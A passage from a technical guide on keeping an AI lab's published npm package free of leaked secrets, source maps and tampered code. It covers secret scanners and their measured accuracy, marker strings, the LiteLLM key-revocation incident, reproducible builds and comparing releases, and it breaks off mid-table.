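The manifest check belongs in the release workflow, between packing and uploading, where it can inspect the tarball that users will get. A check in `prepublishOnly` can cancel the publication by ending with an error, but npm runs that script before it makes the tarball. Anyone publishing from their own computer can also skip the script with npm's `ignore-scripts` setting.

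A list of files becomes less informative as a build combines more of the program into each file. Claude Code now ships as a compiled program for each platform, so a single permitted path covers almost the whole product. A manifest for such a package is easy to write and rarely needs changing, but the lab has to search inside the program for anything that should have stayed internal.

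## Scanning the finished package for secrets and internal material

A manifest check accepts whatever is inside a permitted file, so a lab also has to search the files' contents. Secret scanners do this for credentials such as API keys and passwords, but they can't recognise confidential source code or prompts. The lab has to write its own searches for those.

### Three ways to recognise a credential

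Most scanners start by searching for the fixed formats that many services use for their keys. Amazon's access key IDs, for example, begin with `AKIA`. This works on minified code too, because the bundler shortens names but doesn't change the text of a key. But a scanner needs a pattern for each type of key, and some keys have hardly any format. A key for Azure API Management, a Microsoft service that controls access to companies' internal systems, is 32 hexadecimal digits, and so are many harmless fingerprints.

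The second method looks for strings that seem random, by measuring their Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result is in bits per character. In the word "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the string and six other letters make up 1/8 each:

H = −(2/8 × log₂ 2/8 + 6 × 1/8 × log₂ 1/8) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75

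Now take a 32-digit hexadecimal token in which each of the 16 possible digits appears twice, so that p is 1/16 for each:

H = −16 × 1/16 × log₂ 1/16 = 4

Hexadecimal text has at most four bits of entropy per character. A random token of this length averages about 3.6 because, by chance, it uses some digits more than others.

The detection method in *Secrets That Survive Everything* treats a string as suspicious when its entropy reaches 3.5 bits per character. Roughly a fifth of random 32-digit hexadecimal tokens would fall below that threshold, while `questionPanelId`, an ordinary name that the paper lists among one scanner's false alarms, scores 3.64. The method therefore also requires a nearby label that suggests a secret, such as `apiKey` or `clientSecret`. This removes many false alarms, but it misses a key whose label the bundler has shortened to a single letter.

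The third method is a test call, in which the scanner sends the suspected key to the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the key is live. *Secrets That Survive Everything* advises outside testers against such calls, because they leave log entries and can set off alarms at the service. These concerns matter less for a lab testing its own keys. But the lab shouldn't ignore a key that fails the test, since it may work only from inside the lab's network. Even a dead key shows that the build is putting credentials into the package, and a later build could include a live one.

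### Why a scan of the repository is not enough

Many teams scan their repositories for secrets, often at every commit. That scan would miss the cloud token in Fault B because the build inserts it later. *Secrets That Survive Everything* describes this as a frequent way for credentials to reach users.

In the paper's sample of about 2,000 web assets belonging to one organisation, 113 (5.65%) exposed at least one live credential to every visitor. All 113 had passed the organisation's scans before deployment. The assets were web applications, but similar bundlers build npm packages.

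A scanner has to unpack the artifact first, because a tarball is compressed and its text can't be read directly. It should also open any archives inside and decode text in formats such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In 16 of the 113 applications, developers had encrypted the settings but left the decryption key in the same bundle. An attacker who reads the code can easily decrypt these settings, but a scanner looking for readable keys finds nothing, even after unpacking and decoding.

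The repository still needs its own scan, because it contains old commits that never go into a package and because it is better to find a key before the build copies it.

### How accurate the scanners are

Researchers usually report a scanner's recall, the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are real secrets. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall generally matters more, since the aim is to let no secret through. *Secrets That Survive Everything* warns that people disable a scanner that raises hundreds of false alarms. For a release gate, that warning seems at least as important, because a team that wants to ship today will not read through hundreds of alerts first, and if it disables the scanner, the scanner will catch no secrets.

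That paper also tested nine scanners on a collection of 194 credentials from the 113 applications. Six of the results are below.

| Scanner | Secrets found (of 194) | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 24 | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 8 | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 1,402 | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 89 | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 11 | 78.4% |
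| Nuclei | 7 | 3.6% | 0 | 100% |

The paper's author wrote SecretSifter, and all the applications came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so another lab should expect different percentages. The author took some precautions, such as giving four of the rival scanners six extra patterns for the most common credentials in the collection. These raised TruffleHog's recall on a subset of 129 credentials from 7.0% to 49.6%. A lab that runs a scanner with its default settings may therefore be missing most of its own keys, and could catch many of them by writing patterns for the services it uses.

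All nine scanners missed 27 of the 194 credentials, which only a human analyst had noticed. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 166, but its score is inflated because it had helped to build the collection. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its model can find credentials in code without flagging placeholders or harmless random-looking strings.

Patterns can also fail in ways that an ordinary test would not show. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated artificial keys and changed the text around them. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, found an Amazon key followed by a quotation mark but missed the same key followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Bundled code usually keeps keys inside quotation marks, so this fault would matter mainly for keys in web addresses,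 where an ampersand often comes next. Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, about one key in 64.

TruffleHog had neither problem, but it reported an Amazon key ID only when the matching secret key was nearby. This is sensible, since the ID is useless without the secret, but it could mislead a team testing its release gate. If the team plants a lone key ID in a trial package and TruffleHog doesn't report it, the scanner may still be working.

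Mishra's scanner found all the test keys, Gitleaks found 80% or 90% depending on the test set, and TruffleHog, running without test calls, found 60%. Mishra declined to rank them. Each scanner found either every sample of a given key type or none, so the 400 test keys gave only ten independent observations, too few to show a statistically significant difference between the scanners.

On about 293,000 lines of ordinary source code, all three scanners raised fewer than 0.25 alerts per 1,000 lines. Bundled code can trigger far more because it is full of fingerprints and generated identifiers, which led SecretFinder to raise 1,402 false alarms. A team should therefore test a scanner on its own bundles before relying on results from source code.

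### How often secrets get out

Secrets in published packages are an old problem. Baldwin's guest post on npm's former blog, *Publishing what you mean to publish*, reported finding passwords, authentication tokens and credit card numbers in public packages when npm had about half a million of them. Lakera's more recent scan of npm found live credentials in fewer than one package in a thousand, but it checked only Claude Code's settings file, so the true rate must be higher.

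*Secrets That Survive Everything* cites two larger surveys of the web. A crawl of 10 million pages found 1,748 distinct credentials, 84% of them in JavaScript files, where they stayed for an average of twelve months. A December 2025 scan by the security company Intruder found about 42,000 exposed tokens across some 5 million applications.

*Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) ran Gitleaks on open-source Android projects and reported 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 of them (19.2%), including 151,610 in a single repository. These counts are harder to interpret because they are raw scanner alerts, and given the precision figures above, many may not be secrets.

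The security firm Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list and found verified secrets from 65% of them, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). CyberMaterial's *forbes ai 50 firms leak secrets* instead gives the share as 65% of the companies with a detectable presence on GitHub, which would be fewer companies. Wiz warned that the secrets could expose training data and private models, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*.

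Keeping code private did not always prevent leaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* mentions a company with 14 members and no public repositories that still leaked secrets, and another with 60 public repositories that leaked none. The Wiz study covers GitHub, so it doesn't measure how often AI companies' packages contain secrets, but it suggests that many of these companies handle credentials carelessly enough for it to happen.

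### Four real alerts among fifty false ones

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if real secrets are rare. Suppose a bundle contains 10,000 strings that could be credentials, and 5 of them are. A scanner that catches 80% of real credentials and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless strings would flag 4 real credentials and about 50 harmless strings.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
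| Real secrets | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless strings | 50 | 9,945 | 9,995 |
| All strings | 54 | 9,946 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of the 54 alerts are real, so precision is about 7%, even though the scanner correctly passes 99.5% of harmless strings. If the lab cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%, false alarms would fall from 50 to about 5, and nearly half of the alerts would be real.

A match with a specific key format should stop the release, while a string that only looks random can go to a person for review. The lab can also keep a list of strings that reviewers have found harmless, so that they don't raise an alert at every release. The list should also include keys that their issuers expect to be public, such as those that websites use to display Google Maps.

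Such a list can be dangerous if its entries are too broad. *Secrets That Survive Everything* describes teams that silence alerts about real keys, sometimes because they lack the time or authority to fix the problem. Each exception should cover one exact value. A lab that excludes all of `cli.js` switches off the scan for almost the whole program.

A lab also has an advantage over an outside researcher because it knows many of its own secrets. After the build, a script can search the unpacked artifact for the value of every secret available to the build machine, both as plain text and in common encodings. This would find any value that the bundler copied unchanged, whatever its format, with almost no false alarms if the values are long and random. The search can run on the build machine, which already has the secrets. It would still miss a credential that a developer typed directly into the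 code, so the lab needs an ordinary scanner too.

### Finding embedded source maps

When a bundler appends a source map to the script, the script contains the text `sourceMappingURL=`, followed by `data:` and the encoded map. The check can run as follows:

1. Search every text file in the unpacked artifact for `sourceMappingURL=`.
2. If an encoded map follows, decode it. If a web address follows, check whether outsiders can download the map from there.
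3. Separately, look for any file with the fields `sources` and `mappings`, whatever its name.
4. Stop the release if any of these steps finds a map.

Decoding the map is better than stopping at every match, because some programs include a library that reads source maps, and that library's code contains the same words without any map attached. Decoding also shows whether `sourcesContent` is filled in, and therefore how bad the leak would have been.

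The check for source maps can be strict because they have a defined format. A closed-source client can normally ship without them, so there is little reason to allow exceptions.

### Hostnames, codenames and prompts

Internal hostnames, the names of a company's own servers, are also fairly easy to find if they share an ending, such as `.corp.example.com`, that the lab can search for. If the client has to contact one of these servers, the lab can list that name as an exception.

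Codenames for unreleased models and products have no common form, so the lab needs a list of them. The list is itself sensitive because it names every unannounced project in one place. If it is stored with the release script, everyone who can read the script can also read the list, and a packaging mistake could publish it.

Codenames are often ordinary words, so anyone who obtained plain hashes of them could hash a dictionary and look for matches. A lab can instead use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key held by the scanning service. The service hashes each word in the artifact and compares the results with the stored hashes. To find a codename inside a longer name, such as `enableKestrelMode`, it first has to split the name into words. The method can also raise false alarms for a codename like "Atlas", which may appear in the package for unrelated reasons.

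Proprietary code and prompts have no general pattern to scan for. A company that issues keys chooses a format for them, but a confidential prompt is written in ordinary English, and a confidential function looks much like any other function. They are confidential because the lab has decided not to publish them, and that decision can change on launch day. Registry scans for malware don't help either, since a leaked prompt does no harm to the user who downloads it.

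The lab can at least search for exact passages from its confidential prompts. A bundler that imports a prompt as text copies it unchanged, so a few distinctive sentences from each prompt should be enough. The list of sentences needs the same protection as the list of codenames.

### Planting marker strings

Alternatively, the lab can plant a marker in confidential material, so that the scan only has to look for the marker. A marker is a string that appears nowhere else, such as `DO-NOT-SHIP-` followed by random characters. It reveals nothing about the project, so the scan's settings aren't sensitive.

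The marker has to survive the build. Minification normally removes comments, so a marker in a comment will disappear from `cli.js` even if the confidential code stays. A bundler may also remove a string that the program never uses. In code, the marker should be a string that the module needs when it runs, such as part of a log message. In a prompt stored as a text file, the marker can be any line, although the model will then read it too.

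A second kind of marker can still usefully go in comments. A source map with `sourcesContent` keeps the comments, so if a comment marker turns up anywhere in the artifact, the original source has probably got in. This also works if the source got in another way, such as in a stray backup folder.

When the lab launches a marked feature, someone has to remove its marker or the release will stop. This is a small nuisance, but it forces someone to confirm that the feature is meant to be public. It is more serious if a developer forgets to mark a new confidential module, because the scan finds nothing and the module ships. Any denylist has this weakness. The lab can reduce the risk by keeping confidential modules in one folder and having an automatic check reject any file there that lacks a marker.

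A scan can also miss markers if the build compresses or encrypts the code that contains them. A lab should test for this by building a trial package with a marked module switched on and confirming that the release stops.

### Why LiteLLM should have revoked its key

Finding an exposed key is only useful if somebody then revokes it, as LiteLLM's maintainers learned in October 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs call many companies' AI models through one interface. The best account is LiteLLM's later post, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), because several updates it published during the investigation turned out to be partly wrong.

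On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a system the company used to run AI agents. The team quickly noticed and used a force-push to replace the commit, which removed it from the branch's history. They also noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave access to all the company's repositories. The same evening the attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found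 traces of this theft in LiteLLM's repository.

On 21 October, between 11:39 and 11:40 UTC, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI with an attacker's malware inside. PyPI blocked it at 13:23. By then, users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures quoted in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware stole credentials from the computers that ran it, and within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could access.

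LiteLLM found the key almost immediately, so a better scanner would not have prevented this. The team then removed the visible copy, which does little once a key has been public, because anyone could already have copied it. The commit itself may also have remained. Jensen and Wang's post links to it by its identifier, which suggests that GitHub could still display it in October. Packages have the same problem. Baldwin pointed out that mirrors copy a package as soon as it is published, so the owner has to treat any secret in it as compromised and invalidate that secret.

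A lab should therefore revoke an exposed key before cleaning up. A test call can show whether the service now rejects the key, and the team can keep the incident open until it does. The team should also check the logs for any use of the key while it was exposed. If anyone used it, revoking that one key is not enough. LiteLLM revoked every token for all its internal systems and vendor platforms.

If the key leaked through a build, the lab also has to fix the build, or the next release will contain the new key.

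### Running the scan on example-agent 3.2.0

Suppose the lab unpacks example-agent 3.2.0 and runs all these searches.

| Fault | Does the scan find it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A: source map | Yes | The map's fields, or a comment marker in the source |
| B: cloud token | Yes | A known key format, or a search for the build machine's own secrets |
| C: unannounced module | Only if marked | A marker or codename that survives the build |
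| D: attacker's line | No | Nothing in the line looks secret or internal |

Unlike the manifest check, the scan reads the contents of `cli.js`, so it finds the token in Fault B. The lab should revoke the token even though the gate stopped the release, because the token may also be in test builds or in an earlier version.

For Fault C, suppose the module writes a log message containing a marker. The lab built 3.2.0 with the feature flag on, so the marker is still in `cli.js`, and the scan finds it and stops the release. If the module contained neither a marker nor a listed codename, the scan could not distinguish it from the rest of the program.

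Fault D passes the scan in either case because the attacker's line contains no credential, hostname or marker. The line is suspicious only because it does not come from the lab's source code.

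## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

The attacker's line in Fault D looks like any other code, so neither the manifest check nor the scan finds it, but a second build could. If the lab builds example-agent 3.2.0 again from the same source on a clean machine, the new `cli.js` won't contain the line, and its hash will differ from the first file's. This only works if two untampered builds of the same source produce exactly the same file, and with many build processes they don't.

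### What makes a build reproducible

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call a build process reproducible if, once the source code and everything needed to build it have fixed versions, every build produces a bit-for-bit identical artifact in any environment:

build(s, t, e₁) = build(s, t, e₂) for all environments e₁ and e₂

Here s is the source, and t is the set of tools and libraries the build uses. The environment e is everything else about the machine, such as its clock, its user's name and the folder where the build runs.

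Reproducible builds let users of open-source software check a download without trusting the company that built it. Several independent builders each build the program and publish the hash of the result, and the user compares these hashes with the hash of the download. If the builders disagree, the user can accept the hash that most of them published, so an attacker would have to compromise at least half of them.

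Builds vary because some details of the machine end up in the artifact and because some build steps are random. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe most of the causes below.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes today's date into a manual page | Leave the date out, or set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Build paths | The program records that it came from `/home/zack/tmp` | Record relative paths |
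| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in no fixed order | Sort the list |
| Archive settings | A tar archive stores each file's owner and modification time | Set a fixed owner and time |
| Randomness | Parallel tasks finish in a different order each time | Sort the results and fix any random seeds |
| Leftover memory | Unused parts of a file hold whatever was in memory | Fill them with zeros |
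| Unpinned tools | The second build downloads a newer compiler | Record and fix exact versions |

Timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences between builds of the same source. The environment variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Only tools that support it use this date instead of the clock. Developers usually set it to the time of the last change to the source, so that a build next month carries the same date as a build today.

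An unpinned tool is a different input, t in the formula, but it causes the same mismatch. Solarin and colleagues give the example of tidesurf, a Python package. Its developers built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python code into C. The project's files didn't pin that version, so a later rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C code.

Some projects, including Bitcoin and Tor, at first dealt with these problems by running every build inside a sealed, standardised environment. This hides differences in clocks and folders, but it slows the build and usually does nothing about randomness. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the problems in the build itself.

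To find hidden causes of unreproducible builds, Debian's developers build each package twice under conditions that differ as much as possible. They vary more than 30 things, including the machine's name, language and operating system kernel. For the second build, they also set the clock 18 months ahead and reverse the order in which the file system lists files. Anything in the package that depends on one of these conditions will differ between the two builds.

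Reproducibility tests occasionally turn up material that should not have been in the package, such as a build path, which can disclose a developer's user name. In July 2026 Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, reported adding a category for packages that contain log files to its list of known problems. Log files tend to differ between builds because they record times, and they are also a good example of files shipped by mistake.

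### Reproducible and verifiable

A lab's engineers may be able to reproduce a package perfectly while outsiders cannot, because they don't know how the lab built it. Solarin and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducible artifacts from verifiable ones. An artifact is verifiable if an independent party who has only the published artifact can recover the source revision, build environment and build instructions needed to build an equivalent copy.

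Debian publishes `.buildinfo` files that each list the exact source version, the version of every tool and library installed for the build, and the hashes of the resulting packages. Another builder can use the file to recreate the environment, rerun the build and compare hashes.

npm and PyPI have no equivalent, so a verifier has to guess. The obvious way to find the source revision is to look for a commit tagged with the version number. Researchers who tested this on 2,984 PyPI packages found that it seemed to work for 85% of them, according to Reproducible Builds.

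A signed build record can also lead to the wrong commit. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) gives the example of version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun. The build record named the commit that started the release workflow, but the project had updated its version number in a later commit, so the rebuild produced version 1.5.1. This problem has since been fixed in the rebuilding tool.

Even with the right source, a verifier has to decide how close a match is close enough. Solarin and colleagues define four levels:

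1. **Identical bytes (L1).** The two artifacts have the same hash.
2. **Identical contents (L2).** They contain the same files with the same contents, but the archive's timestamps, file order, compression, ownership or permissions may differ.
3. **Identical code (L3).** Files that the computer doesn't execute, such as documentation and generated metadata, may also differ.
4. **Equivalent behaviour (L4).** The code differs, but an analysis shows that it does the same thing.

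They did not use L4 in their measurements, because such an analysis may be unavailable, incomplete or wrong.

L3 is a reasonable standard for detecting malicious code, which has to run to do harm, but a poor one for confidentiality, because an internal document does harm when someone reads it. A lab comparing its own builds should therefore require L1 or L2.

### How many packages outsiders can verify

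Solarin and colleagues tried to verify the latest release of 34,005 packages from the npm, PyPI, Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby) registries. For each package, their program looked for the source commit, rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands, such as `npm pack`, and compared the result with the published file. The program used no private information or human help.

| | Crates.io | npm | PyPI | RubyGems |
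|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages tested | 9,706 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,299 |
| Rebuild completed, all packages | 83.4% | 61.6% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Rebuild completed, packages without provenance | 74.7% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 70.9% |
| Completed rebuilds that matched at L1–L3, packages without provenance | 87.4% | 52.9% | 64.6% | 79.4% |

The study's main result, in the last row, is that 52.9% to 87.4% of completed rebuilds matched. But many rebuilds did not complete. On npm, the program verified about 27% of the packages without provenance, because only half produced anything to compare and about half of those matched.

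The main obstacle was finding out what the original developers had done to build each package. Crates.io did best partly because its packages contain a record of their source commit. Randomness was a smaller problem. When the program built each package twice, 93% to 100% of the pairs were byte-identical, depending on the registry.

These percentages could be too high as measures of what is possible, because the study left out packages with no public repository, and 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid repository address. They could also be too low, because a verifier who studied each project's build would succeed more often than a program using standard commands.

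To find out why rebuilds differed, the researchers examined 134 packages in detail, with a coding agent doing much of the work. The agent had to test each suspected cause by correcting it and checking whether the match improved. It found 185 causes, of which three kinds made up 61%:

- different versions of build tools or libraries (47)
- changes that the release workflow made to the source, such as inserting a version number (38)
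- files that the workflow generated and the standard commands did not (28)

Unfixed timestamps came next, with 18.

Packages with provenance attestations were verified more often. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds completed, and 73.2% of those matched. Attestations name the source commit. To measure how much this helps, Solarin and colleagues also searched for the same packages' commits without using the attestations. Using the attestation raised the share they could verify by 0.8 percentage points on Crates.io, 1.5 on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Most of the advantage therefore came from how these projects build their software. Projects that adopt attestations probably tend to have tidier builds to begin with.

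Replaying the project's own release workflow rarely helped, even though the workflow contains the steps that the standard commands miss. The researchers tried it on 105 packages from Crates.io and 105 from npm, using a tool that runs GitHub workflows locally, and it improved the result for one Crates.io package and four npm packages. The Crates.io package matched because its workflow specified the correct tool version, which the program had inferred incorrectly. The four npm packages, which had previously failed to build, now built but still didn't match. Even among packages that were easy to reproduce by other means, about nine in ten failed to build this way.

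A package's size, age and popularity made little difference to whether it passed verification, but its build method mattered much more. Packages containing native code, which a compiler translates for one type of processor, passed far less often because the output depends on the compiler and its settings. Bundled npm packages passed more often than packages that npm packed directly from source files.

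### OSS Rebuild

Google's OSS Rebuild service does similar work for popular open-source packages and publishes signed records of the results. It relies more on package-specific build instructions, some of them written by hand. Solarin and colleagues ran both programs on 600 packages from Crates.io, npm and PyPI, half of them already covered by OSS Rebuild. Their program verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild verified 158 (26%).

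The researchers compared their own program with a single version of OSS Rebuild, and they acknowledge that OSS Rebuild might have done better with more configuration or expertise. Much of the gap came from Crates.io packages that OSS Rebuild did not yet cover. It verified none of them, while the researchers' program verified 74%.

OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it did cover, with 46% against 39%. Its hand-maintained instructions handled bundled JavaScript that `npm pack` alone could not reproduce. This comparison is the closest to the case of a coding agent like example-agent, and it suggests that writing down the exact steps for one package is worth the effort.

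### Why rebuilt Python packages rarely match

Dietrich and White tested OSS Rebuild and Oracle's rebuilding tool, macaron, on popular PyPI packages. They began with 12,180 releases and removed those with compiled components, which left 10,449 written purely in Python.

| | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt, of 10,449 | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Rebuilds byte-identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |
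| Rebuilds with confirmed matching source | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Of those, equivalent according to daleq4py | 3,588 (60.2%) | 4,374 (78.9%) |

About 42% of macaron's failures occurred because it could not find the repository or commit. OSS Rebuild had more varied problems, such as finding no suitable published wheel to compare with, or completing a build that did not produce the expected file. For example, it could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support the project's build tool.

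The byte-identical rates are low largely because of metadata. Each wheel contains a file called `WHEEL` that names the tool that built it, for example "setuptools (75.6.0)". If the rebuild uses setuptools 75.6.1, that line changes, and so does the hash of `WHEEL`. The wheel's `RECORD` file lists that hash, so it changes too. The rebuilt wheel therefore has a different hash even though the program is the same.

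If PyPI raised an alert for every rebuild that was not byte-identical, over 80% of rebuilds would cause one. Dietrich and White expect that engineers would soon stop reading them. They wrote a program, daleq4py, to clear the harmless differences automatically. It applies a set of rules, called norm below, that reduce each wheel to a simplified description, and treats two wheels as equivalent if the descriptions are identical:

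norm(wheel₁) = norm(wheel₂)

The rules remove the names of well-known build tools, ignore `RECORD` because the program computes its own hashes, and strip comments and formatting from Python code. The program records which rules it used, so an engineer can check why it accepted a pair.

This recovered three to four times as many rebuilds as the byte-for-byte comparison. The 60.2% and 78.9% apply only to rebuilds whose source matched the published wheel. Out of all 10,449 releases, the program accepted rebuilds for about 34% with macaron and 42% with OSS Rebuild, so most releases still have no successful independent check.

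The rules are also unsuitable for finding accidental disclosure, a purpose Dietrich and White did not design them for. If the only difference between two wheels is a password in a comment, daleq4py would classify them as equivalent because it removes comments before comparing.

### Debian's rule for new packages

In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced on 10 May that it was "time to say that Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Debian's software has kept a new package out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, if nobody can reproduce the package. It also blocks an update if the version already in testing is reproducible and the new one isn't.

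Debian's reproducibility rule for its next release lets older packages that were never reproducible stay, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. Heise's *Debian 14* therefore slightly overstated the rule when it described reproducible builds as mandatory. In a follow-up message, Gevers said the number of exceptions would hopefully fall over time.

The rule relies on reproduce.debian.net, not on the stress test with the altered clock. This service runs a program that Reproducible Builds developed for rebuilding distributions' official packages. It takes the `.buildinfo` file and tries to recreate the package that Debian ships. Gevers acknowledged that some people call this the easy version, but argued that it tests what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they run.

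Most packages pass both tests. Sibaud (2026) reports in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* that, in May, about 98% of the packages that work on any type of processor had passed the service's rebuild. In the stress test, 95.4% of packages for ordinary PC processors were reproducible and 3.3% were not, according to Reproducible Builds. Most of the rest failed to build.

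Nix, a package collection with more than 80,000 packages, has also passed 90% reproducibility. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which Nix users' computers sign the hashes of whatever they build and send them to a shared database. Mismatched hashes show that a package needs attention. The database has collected more than 150,000 reports.

Users can also check rebuild results themselves before installing a package. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a Debian computer checks each package with two independent rebuilders and installs only those with enough signed confirmations.

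Debian's results are much better than npm's or PyPI's, but Debian has an easier task. It builds its packages on its own machines, so it knows how it built them. An AI lab is in the same position with its own software.

### Rebuilding closed-source software

Lamb and Zacchiroli wrote that reproducible builds help only if the source is widely available. That is true for users, who can't rebuild a program without its source. But a lab that wants to know whether someone has tampered with its build machine has the source and can do the rebuild itself:

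1. Record the commit, the exact versions and hashes of all tools and libraries, the build commands and the build settings.
2. Build and pack the artifact on the usual release machine.
3. Have a second machine fetch the source and tools for itself and build from the same record.
4. Compare the hash of every file in the two packages.
5. Stop the release if any hash differs.

The lab avoids most of the obstacles that Solarin and colleagues met because it already knows the commit and compiler version. It still has to remove timestamps and other variation from its build, but only for a few products. If it ships a compiled program for each of eight platforms, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, it has eight pairs of files to compare.

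The second build also supplies the independent hash of `cli.js` that the release manifest lacked.

The two machines should share as little as possible. The DevGuard project, which makes security software, builds its releases both on GitHub Actions and on a separate GitLab service, then compares the hashes, according to Reproducible Builds. An attacker would have to break into both services and make the same change in each.

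Rebuilding on separate machines won't expose a compromised tool if they all download it. Muto and Suzaki, in a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, point out that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files the build actually opens, so that others can check its tools and inputs. A simpler precaution for a lab is to pin the hash of every tool when it is known to be good, though this won't help if the tool was malicious from the start.

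It is also better to do the second build before the release than after someone has a question about it. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. F-Droid had reproduced all of them when it published them, but the researchers could rebuild only 83%. Of those rebuilds, 94% were still identical to the published versions. Missing libraries caused 76% of the failures, so a lab that may need to rebuild an old release should keep its own copies of everything the build downloads.

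Outsiders can confirm that they have the file the lab released, but they have to take the lab's word that it matches the reviewed source. The lab could let an auditor run the rebuild under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would then have to trust the auditor too.

### Rebuilding example-agent 3.2.0

Suppose the lab has removed all the ordinary causes of variation and builds version 3.2.0 again on a second machine.

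| Fault | Do the two builds differ? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: source map | No | The build settings tell both machines to make the map |
| B: cloud token | Only if the machines have different tokens | The bundler copies whatever value it finds |
| C: unannounced module | No | Both builds have the feature flag on |
| D: attacker's line | Yes | Only the first machine has the compromised tool |

The rebuild finds Fault D but not A or C. The map and the module come from the lab's own source and settings, so a second machine that follows the same instructions repeats the mistake. The hashes then match even though both builds are faulty.

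A comparison can give exactly the wrong answer about a source map. If the build always creates the map and an employee deletes it by hand before each release, the package built on the second machine will still contain it. The two packages will then match only when the employee forgets to delete the map and the source leaks. To make the comparison useful, the lab would have to move the deletion into the build instructions.

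Whether a rebuild catches Fault B depends on how the lab sets up the second machine. If both machines have the same token, the bundler inlines it in both builds, the files match, and the comparison misses the leak. The lab can prevent this by deliberately varying the build environment, as Debian does, and giving the second machine a different value for every secret. Any secret that gets into the package then makes the two builds differ.

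Unlike a secret scanner, this test doesn't depend on the secret's format. It would work even if the build encrypted the token, since encrypting two different values gives two different results. It can't find a password that a developer typed into the source, because both machines would copy the same one. If the build needs a working credential, for example to download a private library, the lab has to issue a second valid one for the other machine.

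All of this works only if the builds are otherwise identical. If a timestamp already makes `cli.js` different every time, nobody will notice one more difference. Even when the build is reproducible, a mismatch shows only that something in nine million characters has changed, and someone still has to find out what.

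## Comparing a package with its source and with the previous release

If two builds of example-agent 3.2.0 have different hashes, an engineer can use a comparison program to find the line that differs. The same kind of program can compare the package with the lab's source code or with the previous release. These comparisons can reveal faults that a second build would repeat, including the unannounced module in Fault C.

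### What each comparison can find

Comparing the package with the source tree (all the files in the repository) shows any content that did not come from a reviewed file. This comparison finds the cloud token in Fault B and the attacker's line in Fault D, but not the unannounced module, because the module comes from the lab's own source.

Comparing the artifact with the previous release shows what the lab is about to make public for the first time. If version 3.1.0 was clean, all four faults, including the module, are new in 3.2.0. A reviewer can skip whatever has not changed, since customers already have it.

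Comparing a package with the previous release is reliable only if that release was clean. Several versions of Claude Code from 2025 contained full source maps, so a comparison between two of them would have shown only that the map had changed. A lab should compare each new package with the last one that passed all its checks, even if it has released others since.

Either comparison can follow the same steps:

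1. Unpack both sides into empty folders.
2. Normalise them, which means removing differences that have no significance, such as archive timestamps, and laying out the code in the same way. Keep the comments, because they can contain secrets.
3. Match the files by path. Then match any leftover files by hash, to find those that have only moved.
4. Classify each file as same, changed, added or removed.
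5. Clear the differences that have an approved explanation, and send the rest to a reviewer.

Comparing 3.2.0 with a clean 3.1.0 would give this result:

| File | Class | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md`, `LICENSE.md`, search program | Same | None needed |
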